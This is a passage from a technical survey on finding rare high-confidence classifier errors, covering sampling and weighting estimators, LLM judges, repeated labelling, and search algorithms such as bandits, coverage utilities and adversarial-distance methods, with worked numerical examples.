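| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

At £5 per check, finding a confident error through random checks costs £250, while missing it costs £50. Random checks therefore cost more than the errors they catch, but they can still pay for themselves if those errors reveal a pattern. Once a reviewer knows that night photographs are the problem, finding another error costs only £12.50.

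By the same formula, if $n$ random labels turn up no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. If 150 labels turn up no errors, the invented classifier could still have 160 confident errors. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels that turn up no errors.

### One missed page in 20,000

Attenberg and colleagues worked through a harder case, the hate-speech filter from the first section. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the share is exactly 0.1% and the filter classifies 95% of each kind of page correctly, 20,000 random pages divide like this:

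| | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless pages | 18,981 | 999 |

A reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms. The "95% error rate" printed in the paper must be a mistake for 95% accuracy, because a 95% error rate would produce 19 missed pages and nearly 19,000 false alarms in the same 20,000 pages.

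Checking only the pages that the filter passed avoids the false alarms but hardly shortens the search, because the missed page is one of 18,982. At a minute per page, checking them all takes 316 hours. The missed page may also have had a low confidence score. Attenberg and colleagues warn that finding one error among a capable model's high-confidence predictions may take millions of samples.

### Choosing which predictions to label

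Reviewers rarely sample at random when errors are this scarce. Attenberg and colleagues describe a standard alternative of dividing confidence scores into bins of equal width and checking the same number of predictions from each. Another option is to start with the least confident predictions and work upwards.

To compare these methods, suppose the invented classifier has two classes and its scores are distributed as follows:

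| Confidence score | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |

With a budget of 500 labels, a reviewer can expect to find:

| Method | All errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all predictions | 38 | 8 |
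| 100 from each bin | 142 | 2 |
| Lowest confidence first | 220 | 0 |
| At random from confident predictions only | 10 | 10 |

Sampling evenly across the bins finds almost four times as many errors as random sampling but only a quarter as many confident errors, because it uses 80% of the labels on uncertain predictions. Starting with the lowest scores finds the most errors, but the reviewer would have to check all 2,000 uncertain predictions before reaching a confident one.

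Attenberg and colleagues saw the same effect with real web pages. When they sampled pages by bin, an adult-content classifier had misclassified 16% of them and the hate-speech filter 9%. Most of these errors had scores close to the decision threshold.

Starting just above the confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem. Maurer and Bennette tried this with a threshold of 0.65 and found more errors than a 2018 search algorithm designed to cover a wider range of inputs, but the errors were the easy, low-confidence kind.

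### Keeping an estimate unbiased

A sample that is good for collecting errors can give a badly wrong estimate of how common they are. In the sample of 100 predictions per bin, 142 of 500 (28%) are wrong, while the classifier's true error rate is 7.6%.

The remedy is to weight each labelled prediction by how many predictions it stands for. If prediction $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample $S$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the error rate among all $N$ predictions is

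$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

The estimate is unbiased because prediction $i$ contributes $\ell_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $\ell_i$. In the sample by bins, each label in the lowest bin stands for 2 predictions and each label in the highest for 80. The estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 2 + 40 \times 4 + 30 \times 6 + 20 \times 8 + 2 \times 80}{10{,}000} = 7.6\%$$

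Weighting can correct a sample only if every prediction had some chance of being selected, so it can't correct one that starts with the lowest confidence scores and stops before the confident predictions.

Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate still varies with the sample drawn. If the sample contained three confident errors instead of two, the estimate would rise to 8.4%. Its standard error, the typical distance from the truth, is 1.19 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.16 points of a plain random sample. The difference is much larger for the error rate among confident predictions. The sample by bins provides only 100 labels for estimating that rate, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points, while 500 random labels from the confident predictions give 0.6 points.

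Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of labels among the bins in the way that estimates the overall error rate most precisely. It gives each bin labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for an error rate $p$. For the invented classifier, it assigns 278 of the 500 labels to the top bin and reduces the standard error of the overall rate to 0.87 points. A random sample would need about 850 labels to match that. But the calculation requires each bin's error rate, which the reviewer is trying to find out.

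### Letting another model choose the labels

Recent methods use a second model, called a surrogate, to guess where the errors are. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied this to language models that classify text. Their method picks inputs one at a time, favouring those on which the surrogate expects the tested model to do badly. At the $m$th pick, a plain random draw would give each remaining input the same chance, $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. If the method gave the chosen input a chance of $q_m$ instead, and the budget is $M$ labels, the input's loss gets the weight

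$$w_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m} \cdot \frac{u_m - q_m}{q_m}$$

and the average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate. If every remaining input had the same chance, the weight is 1, as in ordinary random sampling.

Using a surrogate model to choose which inputs to label can find errors that a search of low-confidence predictions would miss. If the tested model predicts one answer with high confidence and the surrogate predicts another, the expected loss is high and the method is likely to select that input for labelling. Across four data sets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

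Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, later found that plain random sampling beat this weighting on two collections of images, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted it to models that write out their answers and could not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, because when the surrogate wrongly predicts a low loss for an input, that input is unlikely to be selected and so gets a huge weight if it is. Confident errors that both models make are inputs of this kind.

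Liu and colleagues got better results from groups of questions than from individual weights. They asked a cheaper model each question ten times, sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers varied in meaning, and used the consistency of the answers to approximate Neyman allocation. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. For GPT-5.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones.

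### Models as labellers

It is cheaper to have a model, called a judge, supply the labels. Suppose a judge checks all 8,000 of the invented classifier's confident predictions and is right 95% of the time, both when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. It flags 152 of the 160 confident errors, but also 392 correct predictions. The apparent confident error rate is 544 / 8,000 = 6.8%, more than three times the true rate.

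The judge's flags are still useful for collecting examples, because a person who rechecks the 544 flagged predictions finds a confident error every 3.6 labels instead of every 50. But the judge may share the classifier's blind spots, and a judge that also mistakes white dogs for cats would not flag those errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites evidence that real classifiers tend to be very similar.

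For estimating the rate, the bias needs correcting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let $a$ be the apparent error rate, $s$ the share of right predictions that the judge accepts, and $d$ the share of wrong ones that it flags. In terms of error rates, the formula is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{a - (1 - s)}{d + s - 1} = \frac{0.068 - 0.05}{0.90} = 2\%$$

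People have to measure $s$ and $d$ on a labelled sample, and small measurement mistakes change the estimate a lot when the model's errors are rare. Measuring $s$ as 0.96 instead of 0.95 changes the estimate to 3.1%, and measuring it as 0.94 changes it to 0.9%.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when this method beats using the same number of human labels to estimate the error rate directly. If the true error rate is 2%, the judge must be right more than 98.1% of the time on both kinds of prediction, even if it can check an unlimited number of them. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. None met the condition for that benchmark, though the best, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition for an easier benchmark.

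Another correction, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to see whether the sample was unlucky:

$$\hat{r} = \text{human rate in sample} - \lambda \times (\text{judge's rate in sample} - \text{judge's rate overall})$$

Suppose a person checks 500 random confident predictions and finds 14 errors, or 2.8%. The judge flags 8% of the same 500, compared with 6.8% of all 8,000. The sample apparently has a higher error rate than the full set, so the formula lowers the estimate. With $\lambda = 0.28$, the best value here, the result is about 2.5%.

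The simplest version sets $\lambda$ to 1. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that, with this judge, the estimate would then need about 2.4 times as many human labels as one that ignores the judge.

With the best $\lambda$ and a large supply of judged predictions, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this to measure how useful an automatic score is. The judge that is right 95% of the time saves 25% of the labels. One that is right 98% of the time, as the classifier's confident predictions are, saves 48%.

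Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. An organisation testing its best model usually has no better model to use as the judge.

Very small samples also give a poor estimate of $\lambda$. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that the tuned method can then do worse than the human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore sets a minimum of 15 human labels. That is far too low for rare errors, since with a confident error rate of 2%, a sample of 15 contains no errors 74% of the time.

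### Expert time, repeated labels and wrong oracles

Some labels require specialists. Liu and colleagues note that verifying a GPQA-Diamond question typically takes several experts. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade language models on business decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the organisation loses access to those experts. This is less of a problem for classification, because the true label of a photograph stays the same when the model changes, while written answers need new grading each time.

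Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and when the model's errors are rare, most of the errors they report will be false. A reviewer who is wrong about 1% of the 18,982 web pages that the filter passed will probably recognise the one hateful page but will also call about 190 harmless pages hateful.

Labelling every page three times and taking the majority would fix most of this, but it would require nearly 38,000 extra labels. Having two more reviewers check only the 191 pages with apparent errors would add 382 labels and leave about 4 false discoveries, provided the reviewers make their mistakes independently. They may not, since a page that confuses one person may well confuse another.

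The labels that a model disagrees with most strongly are the most suspect. Berrada and colleagues traced their method's worst failure to wrong labels in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The tested model gave 136 sentences' labels a probability below 5%, and 67% of those labels were wrong. Of the 45 labels with a probability below 0.7%, 75% were wrong. Removing the 136 sentences resolved the failure. Guo found a similar trend in ImageNet. Of the pictures that one particular classifier got wrong, 28% had a wrong label. That share rose steadily as he required more classifiers to fail on the same picture, reaching 61% when all 66 did.

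The number of repeat labels an apparent error needs depends on how accurate the reviewers are. *Minority Reports* (2025) uses the smallest odd number of labels whose majority meets a target error rate. If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority of three labels is wrong 0.7% of the time and the majority of five is wrong 0.12% of the time, so a target of 0.1% requires seven labels.

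Each repeat label on an item adds less than the one before. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra votes on the same item improved predictions of how a whole panel would vote. On IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech, the first extra vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings tested. In *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which measures agreement between people who mark objects in images, the gains from adding people levelled off after about six to eight.

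Spreading the budget over more predictions makes an estimate more precise, but it can't remove a bias in the labels. If reviewers are wrong 1% of the time and check each prediction once, the invented classifier's confident error rate will look like about 3% instead of 2%, however many predictions they check. Subjective labels may need many more raters per item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's consistent habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure on DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety.

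## Search algorithms that spend a label budget

Checking predictions at random takes about 50 labels to find one of the invented classifier's confident errors. A search algorithm tries to use fewer by choosing each check based on the labels it already has. For example, if the first error is a night photograph, the algorithm might request a label for another night photograph next.

This line of work began with three algorithms from 2016 to 2018. They treat the classifier as a black box that returns a predicted class and a confidence score, and they don't need the training data. The user names a critical class, the predicted class in which a false positive is a serious error. For the hate-speech filter, this would be "harmless". The algorithm searches only the confident predictions of that class and stops when the label budget runs out.

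### Counting errors and charging for labels

The first algorithm came from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who also built the experiment with cats and black dogs. They give each check of an input $x$ a utility:

$$u(x) = \mathbf{1}[o(x) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

Here $o(x)$ is the label from the oracle and $c$ is the critical class, so the first term is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and its weight $\gamma$ was set to 0.2. For text, the cost rose with the number of words, so an error was worth 1 in the shortest review and 0.8 in the longest. For images, every label cost the same, so maximising utility meant finding as many errors as possible.

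The method assumes that confident errors cluster in certain parts of the feature space instead of occurring at random, and that the available features distinguish those parts from the rest. White dogs satisfy both assumptions because their colour sets them apart. In Data-IQ's medical records, the Hard patients have recorded features that look like those of Easy patients, so neither assumption holds. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can beat blind search if the features are uninformative.

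### Partitions that a person can read

Before it buys any labels, the algorithm divides the predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. The reasoning is that a model probably treats such inputs alike, so if one prediction is wrong, its neighbours may be wrong too. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this step descriptive space partitioning:

1. A standard pattern-mining program lists candidate patterns, which are combinations of conditions such as "contains *plot* and does not contain *dull*". For images, the conditions concern the presence of superpixels, small patches of similar pixels.
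2. Each pattern gets a weight. The weight is low if the predictions that match the pattern have similar features and scores, if they differ from those that match other patterns, and if the pattern has few conditions.
3. The algorithm picks the pattern that covers the most predictions per unit of weight, sets those predictions aside, and repeats until it has covered them all.
4. A prediction that matches several of the chosen patterns goes to the one with the nearest centre.

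Finding the set of patterns with the lowest total weight is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. If the weights are positive, picking patterns one at a time guarantees a total within a factor of $\ln N$ of the minimum for $N$ predictions. For 8,000 predictions that factor is about 9, which is too loose to show that the partitions are good, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

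Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how unevenly the errors fell across the partitions. If partition $p$ contains $U_p$ of the $U$ confident errors, the entropy is

$$-\sum_p \frac{U_p}{U} \log_2 \frac{U_p}{U}$$

The entropy is 0 if one partition contains all the errors and 3 if eight partitions share them equally. On all four data sets, it was 32% to 37% lower than for random partitions of the same number and sizes. If errors were spread evenly over eight partitions, lowering the entropy by a third would be equivalent to spreading them evenly over four, so the partitions concentrated the errors only moderately. They did better than k-means, a standard clustering method, whether it used the features, the scores or both.

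### A bandit that chooses where to look

The second step treats the choice of partition as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Each partition is a machine, and each label is a coin.

The algorithm first checks one prediction from every partition. From then on it picks the partition with the highest sum of average utility and a bonus for being little explored. If partition $i$ has received $n_i$ of the $n$ labels so far and has an average utility of $\bar{u}_i$, the basic version of the score is

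$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Three invented partitions, with label costs left out, show how it works:

| Partition | Labels | Errors | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 2.26 |

The next label goes to C. Although A has the higher average, two labels are too few to rule out that C is better.

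Partitions can run out of errors, unlike the slot machines in the textbook form of this problem, which never run out of coins. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older observations less weight. An observation's weight is the number of unchecked predictions left in the partition now, divided by the number left just after the observation. After 10 labels in a partition of 20 predictions, the first observation has a weight of 10/19 = 0.53. In a partition of 200, its weight would still be 190/199 = 0.95. Unlike with other discounting methods, the user doesn't have to choose how fast old observations lose weight.

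The algorithm draws at random within a partition, so the first label is as informative about the remaining predictions as the latest one. This weakens the rationale for the discount. But the discount also reduces the number of labels that the bonus formula counts for a heavily searched partition. This raises that partition's bonus relative to the others and keeps the search there for longer, which may be why the discount helped.

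### Results of the bandit search

Lakkaraju and colleagues used four data sets and gave the classifier a different weakness in each:

| Data | Size | Source of the confident errors | Critical class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 10,000 | Groups of negative sentences removed from training | Positive |
| Subjective and objective sentences about films | 10,000 | Groups of sentences removed in the same way | Objective |
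| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Only black dogs and non-black cats in training | Cat |

They set the confidence threshold at a score of 0.65 and the budget at 20% of the predictions to be searched. For the invented classifier's 8,000 confident predictions, that would be 1,600 labels, or £8,000 at £5 each. The main results are for decision trees, and an appendix covers other kinds of model.

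They compared algorithms by regret, which is how far an algorithm's total utility falls short of that of an ideal player who always draws from the partition with the highest expected utility. Given the same partitions, their bandit had lower regret than all the other bandit algorithms on three of the data sets, but a standard discounting method did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

The full procedure also beat random sampling, a method that checks the least confident predictions first, and two methods that pick the inputs least similar to the training data. The last two had an advantage because they used the training set.

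For the photographs, the superpixels in the descriptions identified the partitions of white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats mentioned in the first section. The algorithm checked the chihuahuas often at first and stopped once it had checked them all.

### Coverage instead of a count

Bansal and Weld (2018) objected in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that scoring a search by the number of errors it finds rewards near-duplicates. An algorithm that has found one misclassified tabby cat can most easily raise its count by looking for more tabbies. In their version of the photograph experiment, the first five errors an optimal bandit found were mostly tabbies near a cage.

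They also point out that five nearly identical errors count as much as five that show how far a blind spot extends, and that an error on a very unusual input counts as much as one on a common kind of input.

Their alternative rewards errors for the predictions they help to explain. Let $S$ be the set of errors found so far, $c_x$ the confidence score of prediction $x$, and $\text{sim}(x, q)$ a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows. The utility is

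$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \; \text{sim}(x, q)$$

where the sum runs over all the predictions to be searched. Each prediction counts as explained to the extent that it resembles the nearest known error.

Suppose there are ten such predictions, all with a score of 0.95, of which six are night photographs and four show snow. Two photographs of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1:

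| Error found | Added to the count | Added to the coverage utility |
|---|---|---|
| A night photograph, found first | 1 | 5.6 |
| A second night photograph | 1 | 0.1 |
| A snow photograph, found after the first night photograph | 1 | 3.1 |
| A snow photograph, found first | 1 | 4.1 |

The first night photograph adds more than the first snow photograph because there are more photographs like it. A second night photograph adds almost nothing because the first already covers similar ones.

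The last two rows show diminishing returns. The same snow photograph adds 4.1 if it comes first and 3.1 if it comes later. An error adds utility only through predictions that it resembles more than any known error does, and there are fewer of these as the set of known errors grows. Finding the best set of a given size is still intractable, but a theorem on functions with diminishing returns guarantees that always picking the error that adds most achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible utility.

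A real search doesn't know where the errors are, so Bansal and Weld multiply the coverage that an error would add by the estimated chance that the prediction is wrong. The estimate starts from the confidence score, and the algorithm updates it for each cluster of similar predictions:

$$\text{chance} = \frac{\lambda \cdot \text{initial chance} + \text{errors found in the cluster}}{\lambda + \text{labels spent in the cluster}}$$

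With an initial chance of 0.05 and $\lambda = 10$, finding 2 errors with 5 labels raises the estimate to 2.5/15 = 0.17.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four data sets, since Lakkaraju and colleagues had not released theirs, and compared their search with the bandit and with an omniscient greedy search that knows where all the errors are:

| Data | Gain over the bandit | Share of the omniscient search's utility |
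|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The shares average 60.9%, the figure the paper highlights. The omniscient search is itself greedy, so the best achievable utility could be higher, which would make the true share lower.

The gains over the bandit are less impressive than they look, because the measure is coverage, which the bandit doesn't try to maximise. Bansal and Weld say that this result was to be expected. They also ran the bandit on k-means clusters, even though the described partitions had concentrated the errors better. The comparison doesn't show which algorithm would be more useful to someone who wants to understand a classifier.

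### Errors that the scores did not predict

Maurer and Bennette objected to both algorithms because, as the first section explained, errors that turn up at the rate the scores predict reveal nothing new. They wanted a search that finds overconfidence, and proposed this utility:

$$W = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1 - c_q} \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{q \in S} d(x, q)$$

The first term rewards each error according to its confidence score $c_q$. The second is the average distance from each of the $n$ predictions to its nearest known error, which penalises a search that stays in one place. This term comes from the facility-location problem, in which a company places warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.

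For the reward, they reason that if a score of $c$ is calibrated, finding an error at that score takes $1/(1-c)$ labels on average. The reward is the logarithm of that number. The last column multiplies it by $1-c$, the chance of an error if the score is calibrated:

| Confidence score | Expected labels per error | Reward for an error | Expected reward per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
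| 0.9 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

The reward for finding an error at 0.99 confidence is more than four times the reward for finding one at 0.65. But the reward doesn't isolate overconfidence. For a calibrated model, labeling a prediction at 0.65 has eight times the expected reward of labeling one at 0.99 (last column). A prediction at 0.99 would need an 8% chance of being wrong, eight times what its score implies, to have the same expected reward as the one at 0.65. Without the logarithm, every calibrated prediction would have an expected reward of exactly 1, and only overconfident ones would exceed it. Maurer and Bennette took the logarithm so that the search would not use a limited budget looking for extremely rare errors.

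Their algorithm also drops the clusters. It estimates each prediction's chance of being wrong with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. After every label, it refits this model to the features and scores of the labelled predictions. Until it has seen at least one right and one wrong prediction, it uses $1-c$ as the estimate.

To compare searches with different goals, Maurer and Bennette divide the number of errors found by the number that the scores predict:

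$$\text{ratio of found to expected errors} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)}$$

where $Q$ is the set of labelled predictions. They adapted it from a medical statistic that compares deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from the patients' initial risk. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 predictions with a score of 0.7 and finds 15 errors. The scores predicted 15, so the ratio is 1. If the reviewer instead checks 50 of the night photographs, which have scores of 0.98 and an error rate of 40%, the scores predict 1 error and the reviewer finds about 20, a ratio of 20.

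A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the search method was effective, though. The invented classifier's confident predictions have an average score of 0.99 and an error rate of 2%, so random sampling would achieve a ratio of 2. Comparing the search with random sampling from the same predictions shows whether the method helped.

Maurer and Bennette ran the algorithms on the same four data sets. On the photographs, the median ratio of their search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and lowest-confidence-first, which checks predictions in increasing order of confidence, starting just above the threshold. Their search typically had the highest ratio on the Amazon reviews too. On the two sets of film sentences, all four methods had similar ratios. The classifiers there were most overconfident just above 0.65, where lowest-confidence-first begins.

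On those two sets, lowest-confidence-first scored higher on Maurer and Bennette's utility than the search they designed for it. They attribute this to the overconfidence near the threshold. The expected rewards suggest another reason, since expected utility is higher for predictions near 0.65 even when the scores there are accurate.

### A conflict over lowest-confidence-first

The two later papers disagree about which search method achieves more coverage. Bansal and Weld report that their search achieved more than lowest-confidence-first on all four data sets. Maurer and Bennette, using data from Bansal and Weld's repository, report that lowest-confidence-first achieved more on all four.

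The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|
| Test data per task | One set of up to 5,000 inputs | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs |
| Image classifier | 2 convolutional and 3 linear layers | 8 convolutional and 2 linear layers |
| Critical class for film reviews | Positive | Negative |
| Critical class for photographs | Dog | Cat |

The repeated samples strengthen Maurer and Bennette's study, because these searches depend heavily on where they start. The critical classes in their preprint are more puzzling. The preprint may use "critical class" to mean the true class of the errors, in which case both studies searched the same predictions. Otherwise they searched different ones. If the training set had no black cats, the target would be black cats in a search among predicted dogs, but pale dogs in a search among predicted cats.

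Maurer and Bennette may also have tested a weaker version of the coverage search. Their formula for choosing the next prediction leaves out the sum over all the predictions that an error would help to explain, and their software may leave it out too.

A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, by the same two researchers and Sean Sisti, used Bansal and Weld's own code. Lowest-confidence-first again achieved high coverage. The coverage search did too, but it mostly checked predictions with low scores, and it had about the same ratio of found to expected errors as random sampling.

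This can happen because the coverage formula weights an error by the confidence of the predictions it explains, not by its own confidence. An error at 0.66 counts as much as one at 0.99 in the same place, and if the scores are accurate, a prediction at 0.66 is 34 times as likely to be wrong. So lowest-confidence-first is competitive on the coverage measure, whichever paper is right about the exact order. Evidence from a team with no stake in either algorithm would help settle which paper is right.

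### What a threshold of 0.65 hides

The conflict matters less if the goal is to find errors in predictions that nobody would otherwise check. A calibrated classifier is wrong on about 35% of the predictions it scores at 0.65, and few organisations would accept such predictions without review.

Suppose half of the invented classifier's errors between 0.6 and 0.7 have scores of at least 0.65. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.65 then increases the number of "confident" errors from 160 to 580. Only 28% of these have scores above 0.9, and they are the hardest to find. An algorithm could do well in all these experiments without finding any of them. The experiments therefore show that a search can find more errors than random sampling among moderately confident predictions, but not that it can do so above 0.9 or 0.99.

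The planted biases also limit the conclusions. To create blind spots in the film sentences, Bansal and Weld trained a decision tree and removed all the training sentences that ended up in one of its branches. Those sentences shared certain words, and the search algorithms used words as features, so this method made both of Lakkaraju and colleagues' assumptions likely to hold. The same is true of the photographs, where the experimenters removed animals by colour.

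Only the Amazon reviews contain a natural change, from electronics to books. On these reviews, the bandit beat the simple baselines, the coverage search reached its highest share of the omniscient result, and Maurer and Bennette's search was usually the most efficient at finding overconfidence. These results are encouraging, but all three papers use the same kind of reviews, so together they test only one natural change.

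Research on testing neural networks has a similar problem, because it usually counts errors regardless of confidence. *DeepGD* (2023) selects inputs that are uncertain and different from one another, and it found more faults than nine other methods. *FAST* (2024) tries to catch the confident errors that methods neglect when they start with uncertain inputs.

*AdaStop* (2026) also checks the least certain predictions first, and reports that this finds four to five times as many faults as random selection. It stops when the estimated fault rate no longer justifies the cost of another label. With the earlier costs of £5 for a label and £50 for an uncaught error, it stops when the rate falls below 10%. The invented classifier's error rate is 20% just below a score of 0.9 and 2% above it, so the search would stop soon after reaching the confident predictions. It would have found all 600 known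 unknowns but hardly any of the 160 confident errors.

### Using small changes to find overconfidence

The later experiment by Bennette, Maurer and Sisti also introduced a search that relies less on the confidence score. It measures how much an image has to change before the classifier changes its prediction. Some images need less change than others with the same score, which suggests that the prediction depends on a fragile feature, such as pale fur. The search works as follows:

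1. For each image, find a slightly altered version that the classifier assigns to a different class, and measure the average change per pixel.
2. Fit a curve that shows the typical change at each confidence score.
3. Label the images that fall furthest below the curve.

The first two steps need no labels. The third compares each image with others of similar confidence, so the search doesn't favor images with low confidence scores.

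*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* tested this on recalibrated neural networks with three image collections. The first was the cats and dogs again. The second was faces, with colour pictures for training and grey ones for testing. The third was footwear, classified by a network that had been trained for too long. Each search could use 50 labels on a random set of 2,000 predictions with confidence above 0.65, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times.

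The bandit, the coverage search, lowest-confidence-first and random sampling all had ratios close to 1 on the cats and dogs and on the footwear, meaning they found errors at about the rate the scores predicted. On the faces, all four had ratios close to 2. Even random sampling did this well because the network was overconfident almost everywhere. The new search had the highest ratio on all three datasets. On the cats and dogs, its ratio was about 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50. Most of the errors it found there were dogs with pale fur or on a pale background.

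The experiment also weakens the case for rewarding diversity. All the searches, including the bandit, spread their labels about equally widely over the images. None got stuck among near-duplicates, the problem Bansal and Weld worried about, although 50 labels may be too few for that to happen.

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended the method to tables of numbers and added the facility-location search to the comparison. They used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, again with planted biases, and gave each search 50 labels for 250 predictions:

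| Data | Overconfidence above 0.65 | Ratio of found to expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | Little or none | About 1 for the new search, below 1 for the others |
| Speech sounds | At lower scores | About 2 for the new search, and eventually for facility location; about 1 or slightly more for the rest |
| Types of yeast | At high scores | Above 1 for every search, highest for the new one |

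The facility-location search started slowly because its statistical model needs an error to learn from. Once it had one, it improved quickly on the speech sounds. The search based on small changes started strongly on the yeast data but declined as it used up the most suspicious predictions. Bennette and colleagues therefore suggest using the search based on small changes to find the first few errors, then switching to the facility-location search.

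Their version for tabular data trains a neural network to imitate the classifier, using 50,000 artificial inputs, and uses that network to work out which changes will alter a prediction. They expect this to work less well for data with many features.

### Searching language models near known errors

The assumption that errors cluster has also held up on much newer models. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched for factual mistakes by eight language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Their method starts with 40 Wikipedia paragraphs and has GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each. When the tested model gets more than half the questions about a paragraph wrong, the method finds similar paragraphs and repeats the process with them. It also drops any starting paragraph if the paragraphs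 it led to produce few errors.

After 20 rounds the search had used 20,000 questions. With equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% for this search and 30% for a rival method. When Song and colleagues replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones, the error rate hardly rose from round to round. They also tried training a small model to predict the mistakes, somewhat as Maurer and Bennette do with logistic regression, but its accuracy stayed below 70%.

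Writing the questions and answers cost about $30 per tested model, or 0.15 cents a question. Five students checked 1,000 of them against the paragraphs and found no mistakes. This method works because GPT-4o wrote each question from a paragraph that contains the answer. Nobody can generate the true label of an existing X-ray this way. The search also ignores confidence scores, so it shows that errors cluster by subject, but not that confident errors do.

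*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) found a similar advantage for assistants that answer questions about meetings. On models from the GPT-5.2 family, a search that learned from earlier results found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. *ProbeLLM* (2026) combines the goals of the first two algorithms. Its utility rewards both finding many different kinds of failure, as Bansal and Weld wanted, and collecting enough examples of each kind to show that the failure is systematic. One part of the search looks for new topics, and another explores cases close to known failures.

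### Spending labels on the boundary of a slice

Once a search has found several similar errors, the remaining labels can help determine whether other inputs belong to the same slice. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied this with online comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. They trained a small classifier to recognise members of a slice from the internal features of the language model Llama 3.1, then requested labels for the comments it was least certain about.

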